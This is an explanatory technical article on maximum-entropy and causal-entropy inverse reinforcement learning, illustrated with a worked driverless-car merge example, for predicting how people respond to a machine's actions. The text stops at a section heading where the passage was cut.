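# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and moment matching for modelling how people respond to a machine's actions

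## The task and the ideas it needs

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method for modelling how people make decisions. An analyst picks a few averages from records of what people did, such as the mean delay that drivers accepted, and looks for the model of behaviour that reproduces those averages and is otherwise as random as possible. The calculation yields one number per average, which the analyst can read as an estimate of how much people care about that quantity. The method combines two older ideas. Edwin Jaynes's *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) proposed a rule for assigning probabilities from partial information. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, set out inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function scores each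 action in each situation.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) combined the two to predict taxi drivers' routes. Their data were GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a map of over 300,000 road segments. They used a fifth of the usable trips to learn how the drivers traded off road type, speed, lanes and turns, then predicted the remaining trips from their start and end points. On average, their predictions matched 78.8% of the route distance, against 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route.

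The roads of Pittsburgh did not react to the taxis. The task is harder when the surroundings include a machine that acts, such as a delivery robot edging onto a crossing, and people respond to it. The machine's designers want to use records of past encounters to predict what people will do when the machine acts again, perhaps more often or in a different way. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the general problem as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Here the people are the unknown process, and the machine, whose program the designers can inspect, is the known one. The designers need a response model, which assigns a probability to each human action given the situation and what the machine has done.

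### A car at a merge

In an invented example small enough to work by hand, the machine is a driverless car that needs to join a lane. It either waits at the edge or nudges into the lane. A human driver coming along the lane then yields or goes. Yielding always delays the driver by 2 seconds. Going causes no delay, but if the machine has nudged, it causes one conflict, such as hard braking. The records contain 50 encounters in which the machine waited and 50 in which it nudged.

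| Machine's action | Drivers who yielded | Drivers who went | Total delay (seconds) | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | 5 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Nudged | 30 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| All 100 encounters | 35 | 65 | 70 | 20 |

So mean delay is 0.70 seconds per encounter and mean conflict is 0.20. Both figures depend on the machine's actions as well as the drivers' responses. If the machine had nudged every time, and drivers had responded to nudges at the same rate, mean delay would have been 1.20 seconds and mean conflict 0.40.

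### States, actions, features

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the starting state, probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a time horizon and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A state describes the situation at the moment of choice. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

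In the merge example, the driver faces one of two states, "the machine waited" or "the machine nudged", and has two actions, to yield or not to yield. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The drivers' observed policy is to yield 10% of the time after a wait and 60% of the time after a nudge. The machine also has a policy, called the machine policy, and in these records it nudges half the time. For the driver, the machine policy is part of the environment because it determines how often each state occurs.

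A feature is a number computed from a state and an action. The example has two features, delay (2 if the driver yields, otherwise 0) and conflict (1 if the driver goes after a nudge, otherwise 0). A moment, often called a feature expectation in the literature, is the average of a feature over behaviour. In the example, the observed moments are 0.70 for delay and 0.20 for conflict. When encounters last many steps, the analyst adds up each feature along the trajectory (the whole sequence of states and actions) and then averages these totals over trajectories.

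### Why infer a reward, and why the answer is not unique

A table of frequencies already gives the 10% and the 60%. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call this direct approach behaviour cloning, which means learning a mapping from states to actions without modelling reward. It is hard to improve on when there is plenty of data and the new encounters are exactly like the recorded ones. But suppose the designers program a slower nudge, so that whoever yields loses 5 seconds. The records don't include that state, so the table has no row for it. A reward function that assigns weights to lost seconds and conflicts still gives a prediction, though it may be wrong.

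According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted rewards both as part of a model of human and animal learning and as a way to build agents that behave well. They also thought a reward often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does. Learning a reward has a practical motive too. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

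Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. This problem is ill-posed because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, a difficulty Ng and Russell called degeneracy.

The merge example shows how widely rewards that explain the same behaviour can differ. Suppose the drivers were more consistent, always going when the machine waits and always yielding when it nudges. If they lose 1 unit of reward per second of delay and 3 per conflict, that behaviour is optimal, since yielding to a nudge loses 2 units and going loses 3. It is also optimal if a conflict loses 3,000 units, or if the reward is zero everywhere, because then every policy is equally good. With the slower nudge,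 however, the best action is to go if a conflict loses 3 units and to yield if it loses 3,000. Gleave and Toyer show more generally that some differences between rewards never affect the optimal policy, but others do, perhaps only in states that no one observed, which are the states for which the designers wanted a reward.

The real records raise a different problem, because drivers sometimes yielded and sometimes went in both states. If all drivers share one reward built from delay and conflict, and all choose optimally, then yielding and going must be equally good in each state. For that to hold after a wait, the weight on delay must be zero. For it to hold after a nudge as well, the weight on conflict must also be zero. Strict optimality can therefore explain these 100 encounters only with zero weights, which are useless because they make every action equally good.

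Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by preferring, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. Ziebart and colleagues object that a later method of this family works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often because people behave imperfectly.

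### Equal moments, equal reward

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward altogether. Assume that reward is linear in the features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ an unknown list of weights. The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;=\; w\cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;=\; w\cdot\mu(\pi),$$

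where $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's list of moments. The weights do not vary, so they come outside the average. It follows that two policies with the same moments earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. In the merge example both would earn $0.70\,w_1 + 0.20\,w_2$, and nobody needs to know $w_1$ or $w_2$ to see that they are equal.

A policy that nearly matches the observed moments has nearly the same expected reward as the drivers. If the absolute values of the reward weights sum to at most 1, the difference in expected reward is no larger than the distance between the two lists of moments. For example, a policy with mean delay 0.75 and mean conflict 0.18 is about 0.054 from the observed moments, so its expected reward differs from the drivers' by at most 0.054.

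The argument depends on having the right features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward contains a part that the features miss, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the largest value of that part. The argument also depends on knowing the moments, which in practice are estimated from a sample. Abbeel and Ng's theorem gives a sufficient number of recorded trajectories, which is roughly 1,750 for two features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a single-step task, a permitted shortfall of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough, since the theorem covers the worst case, but it gives no such guarantee for 100 encounters.

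Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine that performs as well as its teacher, so they only needed it to earn equal reward. Predicting people requires more, because policies that earn the same reward can predict different behaviour. Suppose the analyst matches only mean delay. The observed drivers yield to 10% of waiting cars and 60% of nudging ones, which gives a mean delay of 0.70 seconds. A driver who yields 35% of the time in both states has the same mean delay, and so does one who yields to 70% of waiting cars and never to a nudging one. If only time mattered, all three policies would earn the same reward, but they predict yielding after a nudge 60%, 35% and 0% of the time, respectively.

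Ziebart and colleagues noted that many policies can match the same set of moments, just as many rewards can fit the same policy. Abbeel and Ng had offered no rule for choosing among the matching policies, but Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy provides one.

### Jaynes's principle

The principle needs a measure of randomness. Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, is

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x),$$

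where $x$ runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a 50–50 choice between two actions has entropy 0.69 and a 10–90 choice has 0.33.

According to Holmes's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student. Shannon had used entropy to study communication. Jaynes made it the basis of a general rule of inference, which selects the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with what is known. He called the resulting estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other distribution that fits favours some outcomes over others without support from the data.

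The three drivers share a mean delay of 0.70 seconds but differ in entropy. Averaged over the two states, the entropy is 0.65 for the 35%-everywhere policy, 0.50 for the observed mixture and 0.31 for the perverse driver. No policy with this mean delay has higher entropy than the first, so under the rule an analyst who knows only the mean delay should predict 35% in both states. That prediction is badly off for real drivers, who respond very differently to a wait and a nudge. The error comes from the limited information the analyst has, because the mean delay contains nothing about that difference and maximising entropy doesn't add it.

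With the second moment added, the data determine both unknown probabilities, so maximizing entropy is unnecessary. A mean conflict of 0.20 implies that 40% of drivers went after a nudge and 60% yielded, and the mean delay then implies that 10% yielded after a wait. In real problems, the moments rarely determine the policy. The taxi model had only 22 features for a network of 300,000 segments, so an enormous number of policies match the moments, and the maximum-entropy principle is needed to select one.

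### Why the probabilities are exponential

Maximising entropy under fixed averages always leads to the same mathematical form. Take a finite list of outcomes $x$ with features $f_k(x)$, and require the average of each feature to equal an observed value $c_k$. The standard technique for maximising under constraints is to add each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number (a Lagrange multiplier):

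$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) + \sum_k \theta_k\Big(\sum_x p(x) f_k(x) - c_k\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_x p(x) - 1\Big).$$

The last term makes the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative of $L$ with respect to each $p(x)$ is zero:

$$-\log p(x) - 1 + \sum_k \theta_k f_k(x) + \mu = 0.$$

Solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_k \theta_k f_k(x)\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} \exp\Big(\sum_k \theta_k f_k(x')\Big).$$

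The exponential appears because the derivative of entropy contains a logarithm, which taking the exponential undoes when we solve for $p(x)$. Entropy is concave (it curves downward everywhere) and the constraints are linear, so this solution is the true maximum. The derivation assumes that every outcome has nonzero probability. If the observed averages require an outcome to have zero probability, no finite multipliers will match them.

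A response model has to predict the driver and can take the machine's behaviour as given. As Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, explain, the standard treatment of such side information is to maximise the entropy of the predicted variable given the side information. The same calculation then goes through state by state, each state with its own normalising sum:

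$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a')\big)}.$$

For the merge, with $\theta_1$ multiplying delay and $\theta_2$ multiplying conflict, this becomes

$$P(\text{yield}\mid\text{waited}) = \frac{e^{2\theta_1}}{e^{2\theta_1}+1}, \qquad P(\text{yield}\mid\text{nudged}) = \frac{e^{2\theta_1}}{e^{2\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that bring the moments to 0.70 and 0.20.

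The expression $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ has the same form as Abbeel and Ng's linear reward, with the multipliers as the reward weights, and this connects Jaynes's work to IRL. Two actions with equal reward get equal probability, and each extra unit of reward multiplies an action's odds by $e$, about 2.72. (Some papers treat the weights as costs and put a minus sign in the exponent.) But the multipliers entered the calculation only to enforce averages. Treating them as preferences further assumes that people choose at random in proportion to the exponential of how much they value each action, and a model can match every chosen moment even if that assumption is false.

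For longer encounters, the outcome $x$ can be a whole trajectory if each action has only one possible result. When results are uncertain, as when another party may react, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey instead maximise causal entropy, which conditions each action only on what has happened by then.

The exponential form also gives a second defence of the principle, separate from its being noncommittal. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened, so lower is better. For the distribution above, the log-loss on an outcome $x$ is $\log Z - \theta\cdot f(x)$. Its average is the same, $\log Z - \theta\cdot c$, for every population whose moments equal $c$. Any rival model would do worse when the true distribution is the maximum-entropy distribution itself. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a game in which an adversary picks the truth from everything consistent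 with the data, and the maximum-entropy forecast minimises the worst-case average loss. In the merge example, the delay-only forecast of 35% has an average log-loss of 0.65 for the observed drivers, for the perverse driver, and for anyone else with a mean delay of 0.70 seconds. The guarantee holds only while the true moments stay at their measured values and the machine policy stays the same, and a machine that begins to nudge more often changes both.

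### The ambiguity that remains

The exponential form rules out the zero reward, because with both weights at zero the model predicts a 50–50 choice in each state, which the records contradict. Multiplying all the weights by ten now changes the predictions too, making the choices much less random.

Even so, according to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), IRL stays ill-posed whether one models people as optimal, as maximising causal entropy together with reward, or as choosing in proportion to the exponential of each action's long-run value, because a whole "feasible set" of rewards fits the observed behaviour. For the entropy-based model, that set can be described precisely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the economists Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 result that, once the transition probabilities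 and the discount factor are fixed, behaviour determines the reward up to a "potential", a number attached to each state that one subtracts from the reward on leaving the state and adds, discounted, on reaching it.

In a one-step problem like the merge, this means that adding the same amount to the reward of both actions in a state doesn't change the probability of either, because the amount cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. If drivers hated being nudged, and hated it equally whether they then yielded or went, they would still make the same choices as they do now. The machine chose the nudge and the drivers did not, so we can't learn how much they mind it from records of this kind, however many we collect.

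## Deciding what each predicted action may depend on

In the merge records, the machine moves first and the driver responds, so it is clear what the driver knew. In longer encounters the two take turns, and drivers often have to act before seeing what the machine will do. Suppose approaching drivers can either ease off early, which delays them by 2 seconds, or keep their speed. The machine then either waits or nudges in front. Suppose also that 30% of drivers ease off, and that the machine's program nudges in front of 90% of those who do and 10% of those who don't.

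In the encounters where the machine nudged, 79% of drivers had eased off. The drivers decided before the nudge came, and the figure is high because the machine picks out drivers who slow down. If the machine starts to nudge every time, only 30% of drivers will have eased off, at least until they learn of the change. A designer who relied on the 79% would therefore wrongly expect a machine that always nudges to usually find room.

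Software for driverless cars can make the same mistake. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues built models that predict the probabilities of other road users' actions given a proposed future trajectory for the driverless car. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that such predictions can be overconfident about the car's influence on others, which makes them risky to plan with. They would treat the planned trajectory as an intervention the car imposes on the scene instead of as evidence about how the scene was already unfolding.

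### Causal conditioning

Write $h_t$ for the person's action at step $t$, $m_t$ for the machine's move, and $h_{1:t}$ for all the person's actions up to step $t$. The ordinary conditional probability of the person's actions given the machine's is

$$P(h_{1:T}\mid m_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(h_t \mid h_{1:t-1},\, m_{1:T}).$$

Every factor contains the machine's whole sequence, including moves it has not yet made. Causally conditioned probability, which comes from the theory of communication channels with feedback, cuts that sequence off at the present:

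$$P(h_{1:T}\,\|\,m_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(h_t \mid h_{1:t-1},\, m_{1:t}).$$

The double bar marks the difference. The probability of a complete encounter is then a product of two parts:

$$P(h_{1:T}, m_{1:T}) = P(h_{1:T}\,\|\,m_{1:T})\;\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(m_t\mid m_{1:t-1},\,h_{1:t-1}).$$

The first part is the response model and the second is the machine policy. With this split, designers who reprogram the machine can replace the machine policy and keep the response model, as long as people go on responding to the same history in the same way. Chen and Ziebart use the same kind of split in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* to estimate an unknown system driven by a known control policy. Ordinary conditioning also splits the encounter in two, as $P(h\mid m)\,P(m)$, but $P(m)$ is not the machine policy, because how often each sequence of machine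 moves occurs also depends on the people. Reprogramming the machine generally changes both $P(h\mid m)$ and $P(m)$.

Whether $m_t$ itself belongs in the condition depends on whether the machine or the person moves first. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2009) uses a notation in which the condition includes the machine's actions only up to $m_{t-d}$. The right value is $d=0$ for a driver who has seen the nudge and $d=1$ for one who must decide before it. If the log has ten entries a second and people take half a second to react, $d$ should be about 5.

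People can still act on a guess about the machine's next move. *MILE* (2025) models when a person takes over from a robot, for instance one moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The person has to step in before seeing the robot's action, so the model compares the value of the person's preferred action with the expected value of what they believe the robot will do, allowing for the effort of intervening. A causal model can't use the robot's actual next move, but it can include this belief as part of the history because the belief comes from past experience. It can also include a turn signal or an announced plan.

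### Which entropy to maximise

The causal entropy of the person's actions is the expected value of minus the logarithm of the causally conditioned probability, and it breaks up step by step:

$$H(h_{1:T}\,\|\,m_{1:T}) = E\big[-\log P(h_{1:T}\,\|\,m_{1:T})\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(h_t\mid h_{1:t-1},\,m_{1:t}).$$

Ordinary conditional entropy conditions on $m_{1:T}$ instead of $m_{1:t}$. It cannot exceed causal entropy, because also knowing the machine's later moves cannot increase uncertainty. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of both parties. Gleave and Toyer show that it equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions, which here are the machine's moves.

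For the drivers who ease off 30% of the time, the causal entropy is 0.61, the conditional entropy 0.29 and the trajectory entropy 0.94. The conditional entropy is 0.32 lower than the causal entropy because the machine was reacting to the drivers, not because the drivers knew something about the coming nudge. Permuter and colleagues describe a conservation law that splits the dependence between two sequences exactly into two parts, one running in each direction. In this example, all 0.32 runs from driver to machine.

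Maximising trajectory entropy distorts predictions even with no moments to match. Suppose the machine always nudges a driver who has eased off, but nudges a driver who has kept speed only half the time, at random. With no other information, maximum causal entropy predicts that half of drivers keep speed. Maximum trajectory entropy predicts that two-thirds do, only because the machine is harder to predict afterwards. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the entropy gained this way "bonus entropy" and warns that it can pull a learned policy toward the most random parts of the environment. According to *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), finding the policy with the highest ordinary entropy is also a nonconvex problem, in which a search can settle on an inferior solution, whereas the causal problem has a convex formulation.

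### From whole paths to policies

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential form to whole paths, which works on a deterministic road network (a given turn always leads to the same street). For random environments they imagined drawing all the chance outcomes in advance, one for every action in every state. Once the draw is fixed, the world is deterministic and the exponential form applies. Averaging over every possible draw is generally intractable, so they assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the normalising sum is the same for every draw. This gave

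$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{R(\tau)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\tau$ is a path and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. Each path's weight is its chance times the exponential of its reward.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, who originated this treatment, soon called it approximate in a follow-up, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, which offered a different recursion for random environments. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) call the original derivation heuristic but find an exact justification for the formula. Among all distributions over paths that match the moments, the formula gives the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the environment's dynamics. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign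 to a path.

The trouble is that "all distributions over paths" includes distributions that nobody could bring about. A person chooses actions and the environment determines the results, so any achievable distribution is a product of the environment's probabilities and a policy. In the ratio for such a distribution, the environment's probabilities cancel and only the policy's remain, so the divergence equals minus the causal entropy. Restricting Snoswell, Singh and Ye's problem to achievable distributions therefore turns it into maximising causal entropy. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) gives essentially this reason for the causal version: in a random environment, the best distribution over paths may not factor into the environment's probabilities and a policy.

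Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed the causal principle at thesis length, and the conference paper by Ziebart and colleagues appeared the same year. They maximise causal entropy over policies, match the moments, and hold the environment's probabilities fixed. The solution is

$$\pi(a_t\mid s_t) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(E\big[\text{reward from now on} + \text{entropy of later choices}\;\big|\;s_t,a_t\big]\Big),$$

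which one computes by soft value iteration, a form of backward planning. A known machine policy can take the place of the random environment. The 2013 paper by Ziebart and colleagues also applies the principle to equilibrium strategies in sequential games.

The 2008 formula averages the exponential of the reward over chance outcomes, while the causal formula averages the reward first and then takes the exponential. The two give very different predictions when the reward varies widely between chance outcomes.

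### Paying for luck

Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A traveller can take a sure path that pays 1, or a shortcut that pays 1 or −100 with equal chance. Ignoring discounting, the 2008 form gives these probabilities:

| Path | Chance once chosen | Reward | Chance × exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure path | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.67 |
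| Shortcut, lucky | 1/2 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.33 |
| Shortcut, unlucky | 1/2 | −100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

No way of behaving could produce these figures. Someone who took the shortcut a third of the time would be unlucky on half of those trips and receive an average reward of −15.8, but the average in the table is almost exactly 1. In the causal form, the shortcut's value is its mean reward, −49.5, and the sure path's value is 1. The odds of taking the shortcut are therefore $e^{-50.5}$, a probability of about $10^{-22}$.

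Ziebart and colleagues explain the error by comparing how the two forms value an action. They call the older approach a latent CRF. A conditional random field (CRF) is a model that predicts a sequence from a complete sequence of side information, and "latent" refers to averaging over the part that has not yet happened. If $V(s')$ is the value of ending up in state $s'$, the two values are

$$Q_{\text{latent CRF}} = \log\sum_{s'} \exp\big(V(s') + \log P(s'\mid s,a)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{causal}} = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

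The first expression has the same form as a choice among options, as if the traveller could select the next state in exchange for a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. The penalty for good luck on the shortcut is $\log 2$, or 0.69, which leaves a value of 0.31 against 1 for the sure path. The disaster hardly affects the value, because the traveller doesn't select it. Even a one-in-a-million outcome has a penalty of only 13.8. Gleave and Toyer point out that a path with a high enough reward can therefore receive a probability near 1, although under any real policy a path can be no more probable than its least likely transition.

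The error also affects what the method learns. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) included the risky path in *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks. They supplied demonstrations from an optimal policy, ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds, and measured the reward the learned policies earned. The 2008 method did poorly and the causal method did well. They built the task to expose this flaw, so the result confirms that the flaw survives in a working implementation but does not show how often it matters in practice.

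The uncertain outcome can also be the machine's next move. In the earlier example, the driver must ease off or keep speed before the machine acts. Suppose the machine nudges half the time whatever the driver does, and drivers lose 1 unit per second of delay and 6 per conflict. Easing off then loses 2 units for certain, while keeping speed loses 6 if the machine nudges and nothing if it waits, an average of 3. The causal form predicts that 27% of drivers keep speed, and the 2008 form predicts 79%. In the 2008 form's distribution over paths, the machine nudges only about one in 400 of the drivers who keep speed, although it is programmed to nudge half of them. Even with an infinite loss per conflict, the 2008 form still predicts 79%, because it treats the 50% chance that the machine waits as equivalent to a loss of 0.69 units, which is less than the 2 units lost by easing off.

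A designer who used that distribution would expect conflict in about 0.2% of encounters, but if drivers behaved as the causal form predicts, conflict would occur in 13% of them.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two forms in a simulated game of pursuit and evasion, in which three agents moved on a four-by-four grid. Each agent had its own chance, between 0.2 and 1, that an attempted move would succeed, and a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others. The game continued after agents met. The simulation computed optimal policies for a range of planning horizons, assuming that each agent knew the others' utilities and future policies, and picked among the horizons at random to vary the behaviour. Some of the play was subtle. For example, an evader might help its pursuer corner a more attractive target so that the pursuer would leave it alone. For each of six settings,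 the researchers generated five 40-step trajectories for training and one for testing, and they gave the models each agent's chance of moving successfully.

The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the latent CRF, as measured by perplexity, which is based on log-loss. The experiment favoured the causal model because the simulated agents planned with the true probabilities and never counted on luck. Real people sometimes do, and a driver who keeps speed in the hope that the machine will wait may act more as the 2008 form predicts. This is a reason to model the driver's mistaken belief about the machine explicitly rather than use the 2008 form, which assumes the same optimism everywhere, including where people have none.

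### What the person could have known

The two forms agree when nothing uncertain follows an action. Gleave and Toyer prove this for environments with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, and the taxi network meets the first condition. The forms also give the same probability of yielding after a nudge in the original merge, provided one normalises separately for each machine move, because the driver acts last. The 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still gives the older form, with the environment's probabilities inserted, as the version for stochastic environments. Gleave and Toyer note that two popular methods for large problems, guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, also rely on deterministic dynamics. Other recent work uses the causal principle. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) conditions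 each action on past states only.

Using causal entropy does not help if the analyst includes in the history something the person could not see. Machine logs contain many such things, including planned moves and raw sensor readings. Suppose the half-and-half nudging comes from an internal timer, which designers can read in the log but drivers cannot see. With the timer in the state, the machine's next move is certain, so the two forms agree, and both are wrong. Drivers ease off 73% of the time whether or not a nudge is coming. The only weights that fit are zero for conflict and *plus* 0.5 per second of delay, whereas the true weights are −6 and −1. If drivers had known when a nudge was coming, taking no extra care before one would mean they did not mind conflicts, and easing off when none was coming would mean they enjoyed losing time.

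The mistake shows up when the designers change the machine. Suppose they cut nudging to a quarter of encounters and drivers learn this. The share who ease off should fall to 38% under the true weights, but the fitted weights still predict 73%. In a model without the timer, the true weights fit the records. Other pairs of weights fit equally well if the records cover only one nudging rate, because they give the same trade-off between a certain delay and a half chance of conflict. Records at a second rate that drivers knew about would identify the true pair.

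The model should instead condition each predicted action only on what the person had observed by then. Ziebart and colleagues did this in a simulated car-repair task. A mechanic has an engine that won't start and can either test a part to learn its condition or repair it. Because the mechanic doesn't know at first which part has failed, the model averages over the possible faults, using a published network of fault probabilities. It conditions each predicted action only on earlier tests and repairs. The features are the cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken, and their weights could distinguish an honest mechanic from a greedy or an overbooked one. The researchers generated data by adding random noise to the optimal policy's action values and having the simulated mechanic take the action with the highest resulting value.

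The model predicted the simulated mechanic's next action better than one based on the frequencies of past actions, even with a tenth of the training data. Its error rate soon reached the minimum that the added noise allowed. The advantage over frequency counts is plausible for real mechanics, who also have goals, but the simulated mechanic chose actions almost as the model assumes. The comparison also omits a version of the model that assumes the mechanic knows the hidden faults, so it does not measure how much that mistake would worsen the predictions.

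People may also act on information that the log leaves out. Ziebart and colleagues list this among the sources of uncertainty in observed behaviour, along with noise that makes a person's information differ from the observer's. Suppose drivers can see the machine's front wheels turn before it nudges, but the log does not record wheel angle. Drivers with the same true weights ease off 98% of the time when a nudge is coming and 12% when it is not, but the analyst sees only the combined rate of 55%. If the analyst knows that the loss from delay is 1 unit per second, the fit estimates the loss from a conflict at 4.4 units instead of the true 6, because it treats drivers' responses to the wheels as randomness in their choices.

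## Choosing the moments to match

After learning what people could observe, the analyst chooses the features. Matching the features' moments guarantees equal reward only if people's real reward is a weighted sum of those features.

A longer list of moments covers more possible rewards. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a draft chapter of the textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that, at the extreme, matching the average of every bounded function of behaviour makes the model's distribution identical to the one it copies. With 100 encounters, that would mean copying the records themselves, including accidents of sampling. A shorter list leaves room to generalise, and how the model generalises depends on which moments are on the list.

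### Features that combine both parties' actions

In the merge example, a feature that depends only on the machine's action, such as "the machine nudged", cancels out of the predictions, just as a general dislike of being nudged did. A feature that depends only on the driver's action, such as delay, gives the same prediction after a wait as after a nudge, which is how the delay-only model arrived at 35% for both. To predict a response to the machine, the model needs a feature that combines the two actions. Conflict does this, because it equals 1 only if the machine nudges and the driver goes. (In longer encounters a feature of the machine's action alone can matter, since what drivers do now may affect what the machine does next.)

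Different combinations of features can fit the same records but give different predictions for situations outside them. With delay and conflict as the features, the weights that fit are about −1.10 per second and −2.60 per conflict. If a second analyst instead uses two yes-or-no features, "yielded" and "yielded to a nudge", the weights are −2.20 and +2.60. Both models predict yielding 10% of the time after a wait and 60% after a nudge, so the records give no reason to prefer either. But for the slower nudge, which delays a yielding driver by 5 seconds, the first model predicts that 5% yield, while the second ignores delay and still predicts 60%. If the first is right, a machine that planned with the second would expect most drivers to make room when very few would.

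Leaving out something people care about also distorts the weights on the remaining features. When delay is the only feature, its fitted weight shrinks from −1.10 to −0.31 per second, because the model has to treat drivers' responses to nudges as randomness. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this apparent randomness as a sign that a feature may be missing. Its method estimates the weights together with the rationality coefficient β, which multiplies reward inside the exponential. If a person keeps pushing a robot arm closer to the table, and the robot has no feature for distance to the table, no weights explain the pushes well and the estimate of β is low. This sign is less reliable when the robot has many features, since some combination of them may explain any single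 push fairly well. It may then take many more pushes to tell a missing feature from slight noise.

### The worst-case guarantee

For a given choice of moments, Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 (their Theorem 3) that the maximum-causal-entropy model minimises the worst-case log-loss. It solves

$$\min_{P}\;\max_{\tilde P}\; E_{\tilde P}\big[-\log P(h_{1:T}\,\|\,m_{1:T})\big],$$

where $P$ is the forecast and $\tilde P$ ranges over every way people could respond that produces the observed moments. This is the forecaster's game against an adversary again, now played over whole encounters in which people and the machine take turns.

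To see why the result extends to many steps, write $V(s)$ for the logarithm of the normalising sum in state $s$. The model's log-loss at one step is

$$V(s_t) - \theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t) - E\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

Summing these over an encounter and averaging over encounters leaves $E[V(s_1)] - \theta\cdot c$, where $c$ denotes the observed moments, because the expected value of the next state at one step cancels the actual value at the following step. The adversary can't change this number, so the argument for a single choice also applies here.

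This protects against a large loss but does not make the forecast accurate. A forecaster who knew only the mean delay but correctly guessed 10% and 60% would have an average log-loss of 0.50, compared with 0.65 for the maximum-entropy forecast. If the drivers had been the perverse ones, who never yield to a nudge, the same guess would have had a log-loss of 1.28.

The cancellation works only if the analyst knows the dynamics, meaning the true probability of each next state. The machine's policy is part of those dynamics, so the machine must follow the same policy it used when it produced the records. The moments must be the true ones too, but in practice the analyst has only a sample. Ziebart and colleagues also assume that some policy can achieve the moments and that every action has nonzero probability. They note that the guarantee does not extend to models that maximise another kind of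 entropy and then average over the future, such as the latent CRF.

### Matching imperfect behaviour

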